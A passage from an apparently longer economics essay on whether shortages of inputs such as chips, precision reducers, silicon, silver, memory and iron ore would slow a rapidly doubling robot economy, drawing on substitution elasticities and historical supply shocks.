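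Binder, who posts as djbinder, disagreed, arguing that chip plants are a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs and that building more of them at once can offset long lead times. But this reply was about an economy already arranged for growth, which would have the right number of chip plants from the start. Binder also had not yet checked whether a chip shortage was hidden within a larger industry in the tables.

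Binder's answer depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. In the central estimate, one eight-processor server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, provides as much computing power as about 130 human brains. That is about $3,300 per worker, less than half the cost of the robot body. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude. If each worker needed a thousand times as much computing, the cost would be $3.3 million per worker, and chip plants would no longer be a small part of the economy. Binder accepts that this would slow growth considerably but expects the slowdown to pass quickly, because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

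A robot needs several kinds of chips. Motor controllers and sensors can use older designs, which many plants know how to make. The most advanced processors depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are much harder to produce in large numbers. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives lead times of 12 to 18 months for these machines and suggests that even with human-level AI and capable robots, chip production might grow only 20 to 30 per cent faster than otherwise over the next two or three years. If so, chip production would fall far behind a robot economy that doubled every year.

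The two sides are mostly discussing different periods. Binder makes a good case that chips wouldn't determine the long-run growth rate if computing needs are anywhere near the central estimate. The reader's concern is about the first few doublings, and cheap chip plants wouldn't resolve it, because the limit there is time and experience rather than capital. With yearly doublings, a shortage after the fourth doubling would leave about four years to prepare. That is probably long enough to build more plants of a familiar kind, but it may not be for the most advanced chips, since the lithography suppliers would have to expand first and each new plant would then need time to raise its yield.

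## When an input runs short, does growth stop or find a way round?

A shortage stops growth only if nobody can supply more of the scarce input and producers can't manage with less of it. Producers can usually manage with a little less right away and a lot less after some years.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If copper becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to aluminium, and cable makers respond by using about 5 per cent less copper for each tonne of aluminium, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity of zero means that producers use the inputs in fixed proportions, whatever their prices.

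### What the elasticity does to growth

Let *x* be the amount of a scarce input and *z* the amount of everything else, each as a multiple of its starting level. If the scarce input makes up a share *a* of costs at the start and the elasticity is σ, the standard formula for output is

*y* = [*a* · *x*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) · *z*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

As σ approaches zero, output becomes the smaller of *x* and *z*. As σ approaches one, it becomes *x*^*a* times *z*^(1−*a*).

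Suppose gearboxes make up 10 per cent of costs and their supply stays fixed while all other inputs keep doubling. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Other inputs multiplied by | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| 32 | 1 | 7.8 | 22.6 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 9.9 | 512 |

Whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 1 hardly matters after the other inputs have doubled once, but after ten doublings it changes output more than fiftyfold. An elasticity of one sets no cap on output, while with any elasticity below one, a fixed input caps output at (1/*a*)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. Here, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a cap of 10 times the starting level, so output can double a little over three times.

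A self-expanding economy does worse than the table suggests, because it has to make the other inputs from its own output. Suppose it starts at a growth rate of 0.6 a year and reinvests everything. By the time the other inputs have doubled ten times, their growth rate has fallen to 0.3 if the elasticity is one, and to less than 0.01 if it is 0.5.

At an elasticity of 0.5, the price of gearboxes relative to the price of output rises to 3.3 times its old level after one doubling and 98 times after ten. Somebody would presumably look hard for another way to build a joint long before then, and a formula with a constant elasticity leaves out whatever they might find.

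### Six months without Japanese parts

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month, and many Japanese-owned factories in the United States stopped receiving parts. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used customs and census records to find out how much these factories could still produce.

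Inputs from Japan made up about 22 per cent of costs at the Japanese-owned firms and 1 per cent at other firms. The study compared the Japanese-owned firms with other multinationals, weighted to match them in size and industry. No monthly record of firms' output existed, so the study used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy.

Output fell immediately, by about the same percentage as imports of parts. The firms still had most of their workers and their machines were undamaged, but they could make little use of either without the parts, as we would expect if production followed a fixed recipe. Boehm and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and only 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's labour and capital. Firms without Japanese owners could switch materials more easily, with elasticities of 0.42 to 0.62.

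Car plants do record monthly output, and these separate figures support the proxy. Japanese carmakers' American production was almost 60 per cent below trend in May and back to normal by September.

The elasticities were probably this low because the factories bought specialised parts from their parent companies that no other supplier made. A robot maker that has designed a joint around one firm's reducer would be in much the same position. The damage also spread, because factories that lacked Japanese parts bought less from their other suppliers.

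But total US manufacturing output fell by only about 1 per cent, and the shortage ended when Japanese plants reopened. A firm that expects its usual parts back within months has little reason to redesign its product. Boehm and colleagues warn that an elasticity depends on the period over which it is measured.

### Inputs an industry can do without

American steelmakers buy restaurant meals, so a model that assumes every industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions predicts that closing restaurants would close steel mills. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, tried to remove such mistakes from a model of the British economy during the first Covid-19 lockdown. They had 30 analysts judge whether each of 55 industries could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. The analysts could rate an input as critical, non-critical or in between.

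Energy was the most widely needed input. Analysts rated electricity and gas as critical for almost 60 per cent of industries, according to the study's first version, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020). Wholesale and retail trade could continue without many of its inputs, almost half of which were rated in the middle category.

In May 2020 the team published a forecast that let only critical inputs limit production. It predicted that British GDP would fall by 21.5 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. The official estimate turned out to be 22.1 per cent. When the team later let every input limit production, the model predicted a fall of about 50 per cent under the two most severe versions of the lockdown, some 30 percentage points too deep.

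This is good evidence that most inputs don't bind over a few weeks, but it doesn't show how many do. With milder assumptions about how many people the lockdown kept from work, the version in which every input binds was only 4 to 6 points too pessimistic. Under the mildest assumptions, all the more flexible versions were 8 to 12 points too optimistic. The same fall in total output can result from a small loss of workers if every input binds, or from a larger loss if only some do. The model also assumes that imports never run short, and its forecasts for individual industries were off by about 14 points on average.

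The two-month question is too lenient for a growing economy. A steel mill can operate for two months without new furnaces, builders or engineers, but nobody can build a second mill without them. Pichler and colleagues stopped their simulation after June 2020 partly because their list of inputs an industry could do without was valid only for a short time.

### Germany without Russian gas

In the spring of 2022 Germans argued over whether their economy could survive without Russian gas. Some industry leaders predicted disaster, reasoning that chemical plants need gas and most other factories need chemicals. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, forecast that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 per cent of GDP. They expected a gas shortfall of about 30 per cent and assumed that firms could replace gas, but only with difficulty.

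Russia cut deliveries over the summer and stopped the flow through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, two of whom had worked on the forecast, reviewed the outcome in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany bought gas elsewhere, and households and firms used roughly a fifth less of it. Production fell sharply in the industries that used the most energy, but the feared chain of closures did not happen, and industrial output as a whole held up much better. Some manufacturers imported gas-intensive products, such as ammonia, instead of making them.

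Germany had help from a mild winter and, above all, from trade with the rest of the world. A country can import ammonia when its own plants close, but the world as a whole can't. A robot economy can rely on imports in this way only while its demand is small relative to world supply.

### Why a small loss says little about ten doublings

If output falls only slightly after a one-off cut in an input, that is weak evidence that the economy can manage well with less of it. Under the formula, if an input makes up 1 per cent of costs and has an elasticity of only 0.1, a 30 per cent fall in its supply reduces output by 2.3 per cent, compared with 30 per cent under a fixed recipe.

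If its supply stays constant while every other input doubles, output rises by 64 per cent instead of 100. However many more times the other inputs double, output never exceeds 1.67 times its original level. The same elasticity that made the crisis mild therefore stops growth before output has doubled once.

If the scarce input stays fixed, each doubling of the other inputs halves the amount of it available for each unit of the others. After ten doublings, about a thousandth is left per unit, equivalent to a 99.9 per cent cut. None of these episodes involved a cut close to that size. Firms can also get through a temporary loss by using up stocks, postponing maintenance and waiting for normal supplies to return, but these methods don't work when the gap widens every year.

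But an expanding industry has time that the Japanese-owned factories didn't have. If the economy doubles once a year, engineers have several years to redesign a product before a moderately scarce input becomes very scarce. So industries that ran short of an input as they grew are a closer comparison than disasters.

Long-run estimates are much higher. Peter and Ruane (2023), in *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, studied Indian manufacturing plants after the country cut its tariffs in the 1990s, which made some materials much cheaper relative to others. They found that over several years the plants readily replaced one material with another, and the elasticity of substitution was well above one.

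If that held for every input, no single shortage could stop growth. With an elasticity of 2 and gearboxes again at 10 per cent of costs, an economy that started out growing at 0.6 a year would still grow at about 0.49 a year with almost no gearboxes. But the result for materials doesn't apply to every input. Polyester can replace cotton in a shirt, but nothing can replace electricity in an aluminium smelter. The Indian plants were also responding to tariff changes, which are tiny compared with a hundredfold rise in price.

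### The case that every link matters

Supporters of the broad view can point to slower and larger patterns than these shocks. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) argue that American productivity grew slowly during decades of rapid progress in electronics because progress was too uneven across industries. An industry improves its own products more easily when all its suppliers are improving, so fast progress by chipmakers helps less if makers of other parts don't improve.

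In their data, industries whose suppliers progressed at very different rates had slower productivity growth, even when the suppliers' average progress was the same. They estimate that US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if the spread in suppliers' rates of progress had stayed at its 1977–1987 level.

This estimate comes from correlations, and it concerns innovation rather than quantity. A robot economy could double by building a second copy of each existing plant, without improving anything. The finding matters more for forecasts in which better technology speeds up the doublings, because that requires progress in castings and bearings as well as in computing.

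Jones and Tonetti make the most general argument. They divide production into tasks, all of them essential, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital, which they regard as an upper limit for theirs, range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They also note that a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income going to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. When an input becomes abundant and its share of income falls, other inputs must be holding back its use.

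At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by only 18 per cent if machines did all the work behind a third of GDP with infinite productivity. Even infinite productivity in 95 per cent of tasks would raise output to only about 3.6 times its original level. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinite productivity in the same third of GDP would raise output by 50 per cent, which is also what the 1/(1 − *X*) formula gives.

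History offers some support for this. According to one estimate, if Americans had automated no further tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87 per cent of the productivity growth that followed. Most of the gain therefore came from giving machines new tasks.

Their forecast of slow growth assumes that automation continues as it has in the past. In a faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A later run in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) reaches 13 per cent by 2040. In the working paper of the same name, Jones still expects large gains to come late, because they require automating the vast majority of weak links.

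### What if the weak link is no longer human?

In these models, human labour is the input that lags, and people improve slowly at their work. The models therefore show what happens when one large input barely grows while the rest grow fast, but they don't show that a low elasticity of substitution would slow an economy in which every input can grow.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, model economies that can invest in new workers as they do in machines. In one model, where an AI system that replaces a worker costs $15,000, the economy grows by more than 30 per cent a year if it saves at least a fifth of its income, even without improvements in technology. The model's only inputs are labour and capital, so no other input can run short. Erdil and Besiroglu list land, energy and capital among the inputs that might still hold growth back, and put the chance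 of explosive growth this century at about even.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, traces nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general physical work. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, while Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration implies the 2040s or later. Once robots can do such work, Bayesian Investor argues, the elasticity will no longer matter, and the remaining weak links will be things like energy.

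An economy can keep growing even when it cannot substitute one input for another. In the toy economy of machines and energy, the elasticity of substitution is zero, but the economy still grows at 0.6 a year for ever because it produces both inputs itself. The fixed recipe only determines how much of each it has to make. But if the energy supply could grow at only 0.2 a year, growth in machine output would have to slow to 0.2 as well. The elasticity therefore matters for any input whose supply lags behind, whether human labour, iridium or the output of a lithography firm. Replacing human workers removes the largest such input but leaves the others.

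Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, inventors would have a strong reason to work on whichever task was holding back the rest, because solving it would bring the largest reward. This is plausible, although a high reward doesn't guarantee a solution. High cobalt prices in some years did lead to a solution, but decades of high rewards have not made advanced chips easy to manufacture.

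### Engineering ways round

Engineers can often avoid a scarce input, but the replacement usually needs more of something else.

Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and overhead power lines already use it. Because it conducts less well, an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one, but it weighs half as much. Smelting the half-tonne of aluminium that replaces a tonne of copper takes about 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity. Thicker wire also takes up more room in a motor, and there is little spare room in a robot's joints. A copper shortage would therefore be much easier to work around in the grid than in robots.

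Batteries can do without cobalt. Lithium iron phosphate cells contain neither cobalt nor nickel, and carmakers already use them in large numbers because they are cheaper and last longer. They store perhaps a third less energy per kilogram. That hardly matters for a battery beside a solar farm, but a humanoid would have to carry more weight or recharge more often. Switching to them has little downside for most uses and removes much of the demand behind the cobalt problem.

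Simpler hands would save many of a robot's scarce parts, because a gripper with two or three fingers needs far fewer actuators than a humanlike hand. The robot could no longer do some jobs that need fine handling, though it may lose fewer than one would expect. Bayesian Investor cites two robot-learning projects, *ALOHA Unleashed* and π0, as signs that better software can make up for limited hardware. A factory can also redesign its products so that a gripper can assemble them, though this requires new tooling.

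The most far-reaching substitution is to replace equipment with labour. American manufacturers have spent decades replacing expensive workers with machines, so today's production methods need a lot of equipment. Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage. At that price, an old steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery might be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

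To estimate the gain, Binder combined US input-output tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and used a computer to choose the cheapest recipe for each good that had stayed similar enough to compare. With only the most comparable goods, such as those measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, the maximum growth rate rose from 0.88 to 1.12 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about nine and a half months to seven and a half. Including less comparable goods raises the rate further, but those results are less reliable because a machine from 1987 may not do the job of one from 2017.

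Binder also tried the standard formula, using an elasticity between labour and equipment within the range economists have measured at individual plants. In this calculation, half of all industries cut their equipment per unit of output by more than 50%, and half more than doubled their use of robots and computers. Binder warns against taking these figures too seriously, because the elasticities were measured from small changes in wages and the calculation applies them to a collapse in the price of labour.

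Lighter, less durable equipment would save capital too. If the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. Binder estimates that making it 10 or 20 per cent cheaper at the expense of durability would cause only slightly more wear. But engineers can't thin out everything, because a foundation, for example, has to carry its load however soon the owner plans to replace the building.

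Older recipes would help least with the shortage a robot economy is likely to meet first, that of precision reducers. These recipes save machinery and buildings by using more workers, which in this economy are robots. A steel mill built to a 1947 recipe would need more robots than a modern one, and therefore more reducers.

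## What happened when real industries kept doubling?

Solar panels, AI computing and Chinese steel each grew for years until they needed more of some input than suppliers could easily provide. Buyers then paid several times the old price for that input, but all three industries kept growing during the shortages. Prices jumped when each industry was using only a fifth to two-fifths of the supply.

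### Solar panels and silicon

Most solar cells are made from polysilicon, the very pure silicon also used in computer chips. Until the early 2000s, chipmakers bought nearly all of it, a fairly steady 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year, according to pv magazine's *What’s next for polysilicon?* (2021). Solar companies at first bought scrap from chip factories. When chip demand slumped in 1998 and again after 2000, polysilicon makers used their idle plants to produce a cheaper, less pure grade for solar cells, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market*.

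World output of solar cells rose from about 290 megawatts in 2000 to about 1,200 in 2004, doubling every two years. Sun & Wind Energy's *Full steam ahead* (2006) gives an average of 13 grams of silicon per watt for 2004. At that rate, the cells made in 2000 would have taken about 3,800 tonnes. By the end of 2004 the world could make 29,100 tonnes of polysilicon a year, and chipmakers needed 18,500. Chipmakers' rejects and surplus stock added 3,700 tonnes, which left 14,300 for solar. That is about 3.8 times what the 2000 cells took, so headroom in 2000 was about 3.8, or just under two doublings at two years each. The headroom rule therefore puts the shortage in early 2004.

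The silicon shortage began at almost exactly the calculated time, after Germany raised its subsidies for solar power. The calculation has the benefit of hindsight, since it uses supply figures for 2004. But as early as 1999, a study for the European Commission concluded that the solar industry would run short of silicon towards 2005. Forecasters found it harder to judge how fast demand would grow than how much spare silicon there was. In 2002, two industry veterans published a scenario in which solar's demand for silicon grew far more slowly than it actually did.

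Nobody acted on the warning in time. Polysilicon makers had just lost money by building too much capacity for chipmakers and wouldn't expand again without firm commitments. Solar companies could buy silicon cheaply on the spot market, so they saw no reason to pay in advance for plants they would need later.

Polysilicon cost about $24 a kilogram in 2003. By 2006 buyers were paying $50 to $80 under long-term contracts and up to $330 for immediate delivery. The spot price peaked at $475 in April 2008, according to Bernreuter's *Déjà vu on the polysilicon market* (2024). Few companies bought all their silicon at that price, but even contract prices had passed $200.

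Solar still grew slightly faster than before. Cell output reached about 7,000 megawatts in 2008, nearly six times as much as in 2004. Existing polysilicon makers enlarged their plants, and chip companies sold some of their stockpiles because the price was so high. Solar companies also cut thinner wafers and made better cells. By 2006 they needed about 10 grams of silicon per watt, so each tonne made 30 per cent more cells than in 2004.

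Growth might have been faster without the shortage. Solar panels had been getting cheaper for about 40 years until rising silicon prices abruptly stopped the decline, according to The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008). Peter Fath, a consultant quoted by Sun & Wind Energy, estimated in 2006 that manufacturers could sell panels at a reasonable profit for about €2.45 a watt, while the actual price was €3.40. The industry caused some of the scarcity itself. Wieland Koornstra, who ran a solar company, thought final customers were only about 10 per cent short of panels. Chinese wafer and cell makers had built too many factories and were paying almost anything for silicon to keep them running.

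A new polysilicon plant can easily take three years to design, build and bring up to full output. The number of plants rose from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010, when the spot price fell to $55. More than 40 had closed by early 2013. Over a dozen companies had been working on new ways to purify silicon, but many projects ran late. The two largest producers based their planned expansion entirely on the established process. Their reliance on it is encouraging for a robot economy, which would mostly need to copy plants that already work.

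In the long run, the solar industry had to expand its silicon supply enormously. Cell output doubled about nine times between 2004 and 2024. Each gigawatt installed in 2023 needed only a quarter of the silicon it would have needed in 2006, which offset two of those doublings. New plants had to supply the rest. By the end of 2024, Chinese polysilicon makers could produce about 3.25 million tonnes a year, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage*, roughly 110 times what the world could make in 2004. There was still another shortage in 2022, followed by a large surplus two years later.

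### Silver in solar panels

Thin lines of silver carry the current from the surface of a solar cell. Silver production is harder to expand than polysilicon production because most silver is a by-product of mining lead, zinc, copper and gold. Mines produce about as much silver now as in the mid-2010s.

Solar panel makers used roughly 80 million ounces of silver in 2016, about 8 per cent of the world's supply. In 2024 they used nearly 200 million, about 20 per cent. The capacity of new panels installed each year grew about eightfold over the same period, so the silver used per watt fell by around 70 per cent.

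Suppose panel makers could get half of a fixed silver supply. Under the headroom rule, they would have run short in 2023 if they had kept using as much silver per watt as in 2016. At the rate their silver use actually grew, they would run short around 2033. The price of silver more than doubled before then, during 2025, but solar was only part of the reason, because many investors also wanted more silver that year.

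Some Chinese manufacturers had begun to replace silver with copper by 2026. Copper is far cheaper and conducts nearly as well, but it corrodes more easily and can damage the cell if it seeps into the silicon, so the switch requires new equipment and extra care. The solar industry has therefore multiplied the supply of one scarce material, silicon, and has begun replacing the other, silver.

### AI computing and memory chips

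AI computing has grown much faster than solar power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold.

An AI processor combines a logic chip, which does the calculations, with stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A process called advanced packaging joins them. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced logic chips.

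Packaging and HBM had hardly any buyers outside AI, so AI companies could take little supply from others. The headroom was close to one, so the rule correctly implies a shortage from the start. AI computing could then grow only as fast as suppliers expanded or engineers got more out of each part. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC raised its packaging capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later. That eased the packaging shortage during 2025, but HBM then became the main limit. Customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

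Logic chips were easier to get, since AI companies could outbid makers of phones and PCs. If AI companies could get half of the 2025 supply, their use could double about twice before reaching that limit, which would take about a year and a half at the present pace. Newer designs get more computing from each wafer, so the supply should last longer. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

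The shortage then spread to ordinary memory. HBM is a type of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer and phone, and the same companies make both. In 2025 HBM sales were about $35 billion, a little under a quarter of all DRAM revenue. Suppose AI's use of DRAM doubled every nine months, total supply grew by about 17 per cent a year, and AI companies could get up to half of it. They would reach that limit after about a year, in the middle of 2026. This estimate is crude because HBM costs more per bit than other memory and AI data centres also use ordinary DRAM.

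Memory prices took off in late 2025. A common 16-gigabit memory chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 the following September, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. DRAM makers' revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Evertiq, *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) to more than $192 billion a year later (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). The quantity of DRAM shipped grew by only about 4 per cent in the second of those quarters.

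Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, gives a clearer comparison of price and quantity. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that revenue rose by around 400 per cent in a year while the amount of memory shipped rose by 14 per cent, so the average price must have more than quadrupled. Even if the higher price caused all of the extra supply, the supply elasticity over the year was only about 0.09. The elasticity of about 2 estimated for ordinary swings in demand at American factories close to capacity would therefore be a poor guide to a boom like this one.

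#### Who went without

AI companies got more memory partly because phone and PC makers got less. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 per cent, TechRadar reports, and Samsung lost money on phones while earning record profits overall. Memory makers have kept moving capacity to server chips. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that phone makers still struggle to get enough memory even though they are making fewer phones, and that the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027.

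By June 2026 the shortage had reached almost every kind of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026). In the third quarter, revenue from DDR, the standard memory in PCs and servers, was six times its level a year earlier, while HBM revenue had nearly doubled.

One reason is that the mix of processors in AI data centres changed. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using other software, need more general-purpose processors, and these use ordinary memory. Data centres used to install four AI processors for every general-purpose one, and now install two, according to the research firm Counterpoint's figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). An estimate of the headroom for ordinary memory based on the data centres of 2024 would therefore have been too high, even with accurate supply figures.

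#### Has the shortage slowed AI?

So far the shortage has had no clear effect on the growth of AI computing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

The effect could become clearer in 2027. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 50 per cent that year, while the share going to memory rises from 47 to 68 per cent. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 goes to everything other than memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 of it on everything other than memory. That is about 10 per cent less than in 2026, even though total spending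 would be a record. Better chips could still keep computing power growing, but higher memory prices would use up the whole increase in the budget.

The main new memory plants are not due to start production until 2028, according to 凤凰网. Until then, extra supply must come mostly from existing plants and smaller producers. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of DRAM revenue from 5 to 9 per cent in a year, as 박 reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026). The new plants will start production more than two years after the first big price rises, long enough for AI computing to double about three times at its present pace.

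### Chinese steel and iron ore

China's steel industry grew more slowly but was far larger. According to the World Steel Association, it made about 130 million tonnes in 2000 and about 490 million in 2007. That is a doubling about every three and a half years. Output passed 800 million tonnes in 2013.

Chinese iron ore is low-grade, so steelmakers relied more and more on imports. Chinese customs recorded about 70 million tonnes of imported ore in 2000 and 275 million in 2005. Imports doubled every two and a half years, and China's share of the ore shipped by sea rose from about 16 per cent to about 42 per cent.

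Total seaborne trade grew by about 8 per cent a year. If China could get half of it, the headroom rule predicts a shortage in mid-2006. At the time, mining companies and steelmakers agreed prices once a year, and the price for 2005 rose by 71.5 per cent, so the rule's prediction was a little over a year late, much as it was for memory. China later took well over half of the trade, partly because steelmakers in other countries cut production during the 2008–09 financial crisis.

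Expensive ore didn't stop the steel industry from growing either. The spot price of imported ore reached about $190 a tonne in early 2011, but by then steel output was well above its 2007 level. Builders and manufacturers in China paid more for steel, and steelmakers also bought ore from Chinese mines that were profitable only at high prices.

New iron ore supply took much longer to add than new silicon supply. A large mine in Western Australia needs a railway and a port as well as diggers. Fortescue, founded in 2003, shipped its first ore in 2008. Most of the new Australian supply arrived between 2012 and 2014, just as Chinese demand was levelling off, and the price fell below $40 a tonne by the end of 2015.

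Coking coal and ships ran short as well as ore. The price of coking coal, which is also used to make steel, rose steeply in 2008, and at the peak that year a large ore carrier cost more than $200,000 a day to hire. Ships were expensive for a much shorter time than ore, because the financial crisis cut trade just as shipyards were delivering new ships.

### Comparing the shortages

| Input | Doubling time of the industry's use | Share at the start | Shortage date from the headroom rule | When prices jumped | Share when prices jumped | Main new supply |
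|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon for solar cells | 2 years | 12% (2000) | Early 2004 | 2004–05 | About two-fifths | 2009–10 |
| DRAM for AI | 9 months | 23% (2025) | Mid-2026 | Late 2025 | About a quarter | 2028, expected |
| Imported ore for Chinese steel | 2.5 years | 16% (2000) | Mid-2006 | 2005 | About two-fifths | 2012–14 |
| Silver for solar cells | 6 years | 8% (2016) | About 2033 | 2025 | About a fifth | None; some makers are switching to copper |

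The DRAM shares count only HBM, by value, so AI's true share was higher. The rule's dates were within about a year of the actual ones for silicon, memory and ore. They were far off for silver, where the growing industry was not the only cause of the price rise. Every forecast that assumed half the supply was available was too late, which makes sense because other buyers resist giving up half of a market.

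If prices usually jump when an industry takes between a fifth and two-fifths of an input's supply, robot makers have less time than the total supply suggests. World output of precision reducers is enough for five doublings of humanoid production from its 2025 level. A fifth of that output is enough for only about 2.6 doublings, and two-fifths for about 3.6. If humanoid production doubled every six months and reducer supply didn't grow, prices would jump between late 2026 and spring 2027, up to a year before the supply ran out. This is only a rule of thumb, because it is based on four cases.

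The history partly supports both sides of the dispute over which inputs must grow. In 2004 solar companies were short of silicon, and money spent on it did the most good. They didn't have to organise the expansion of glass or aluminium yet, even though they would eventually need a lot of both. But new shortages kept appearing as the industries grew, and they came much faster in AI. Packaging, HBM and ordinary memory all ran short within about two years, while in solar two decades separated the first silicon shortage from the jump in silver prices.

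### How far the comparison goes

A robot economy that doubled every year would grow faster than solar or steel and a little more slowly than AI computing. The most important comparison is between its growth and the time it takes to build new plants. A polysilicon plant takes three years to build, and in that time demand grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every two years and eightfold if it doubles every year. Investors were too cautious to build enough for the solar industry, and they would have to take much larger risks to supply a robot economy.

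Robots could shorten construction, and a robot economy might plan further ahead than solar companies did. Hesitation contributed as much to the silicon shortage as building times did, since the warning came about five years ahead and a plant took three years to build. Memory-chip makers also remember past gluts, so better forecasts alone may not persuade them to build.

A bigger difference is that all three industries could draw on a much larger economy. Polysilicon makers bought steel, electrical equipment and construction work without noticeably affecting their supply, and AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory. An economy made up mostly of robots would have few other buyers to outbid, so these cases are a better guide to a young robot industry than to that kind of economy.

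War production comes closer to a whole economy changing direction. Denain and Rivière compared growth before and after sudden increases in demand. In the Second World War, American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, and synthetic rubber output went from flat to growing 4.65-fold a year, so both were doubling in well under a year. But the government could take car factories and materials away from civilians, and the rubber industry still took four years to build from almost nothing. A country can do this for a few industries at a time, which again is easier than expanding everything.

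These examples are also a biased sample. Solar power, AI and Chinese steel are famous because they kept growing. An industry that ran into a shortage it couldn't solve would have stayed small, and few people would now study its supply chain. Even within solar, dozens of planned polysilicon plants failed, and almost half the companies that tried to sell a cheaper, less refined grade of silicon had disappeared by the end of 2010.

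The selection is also biased in the other direction, because all three industries are here for their well-known shortages, and industries that doubled several times without one attract less attention. So we can't infer from these cases how often a growing industry runs short of something, or how often a shortage stops it for good. They are better evidence of how long relief takes when it comes, which was about five years for silicon and seven to nine for iron ore.

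## Must all inputs grow together from the start?

In the long run, every industry in the self-reproducing core has to grow at the same rate, but they can grow at different rates at first. The United States makes far too little machinery for fast growth and more than enough furniture. Investors could expand every industry at once, or expand a few first and let the rest follow. Economists debated much the same choice for poor countries in the 1940s and 1950s.

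### Balanced and unbalanced growth

In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) wrote about a region where roughly a quarter of the people had too little work. He imagined 20,000 of them leaving the land to work in a large shoe factory. They would spend their wages mostly on other things, so the factory would struggle to sell its shoes. If a million workers instead went into a range of industries that made the goods such workers buy, they would be one another's customers, and a factory that was a bad investment alone could become a good one.

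He wanted a single trust to plan all the new industries as if they were one huge firm. A private power company ignores the profits that its electricity makes possible for makers of electrical equipment, but the trust would count them. He opposed starting with railways and power stations, at least in Eastern Europe, because nobody could know where to put them without a plan for the industries they would serve.

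The historian Alacevich (2019) notes that economists credit this article with the first full statement of the "big push" and "balanced growth" theories, which soon became orthodoxy. Ragnar Nurkse developed the case in 1953. Because poor people buy little, investors have no reason to build modern factories, and people stay poor. Nurkse thought that a wave of investment across many industries could break this cycle by enlarging the market for all of them.

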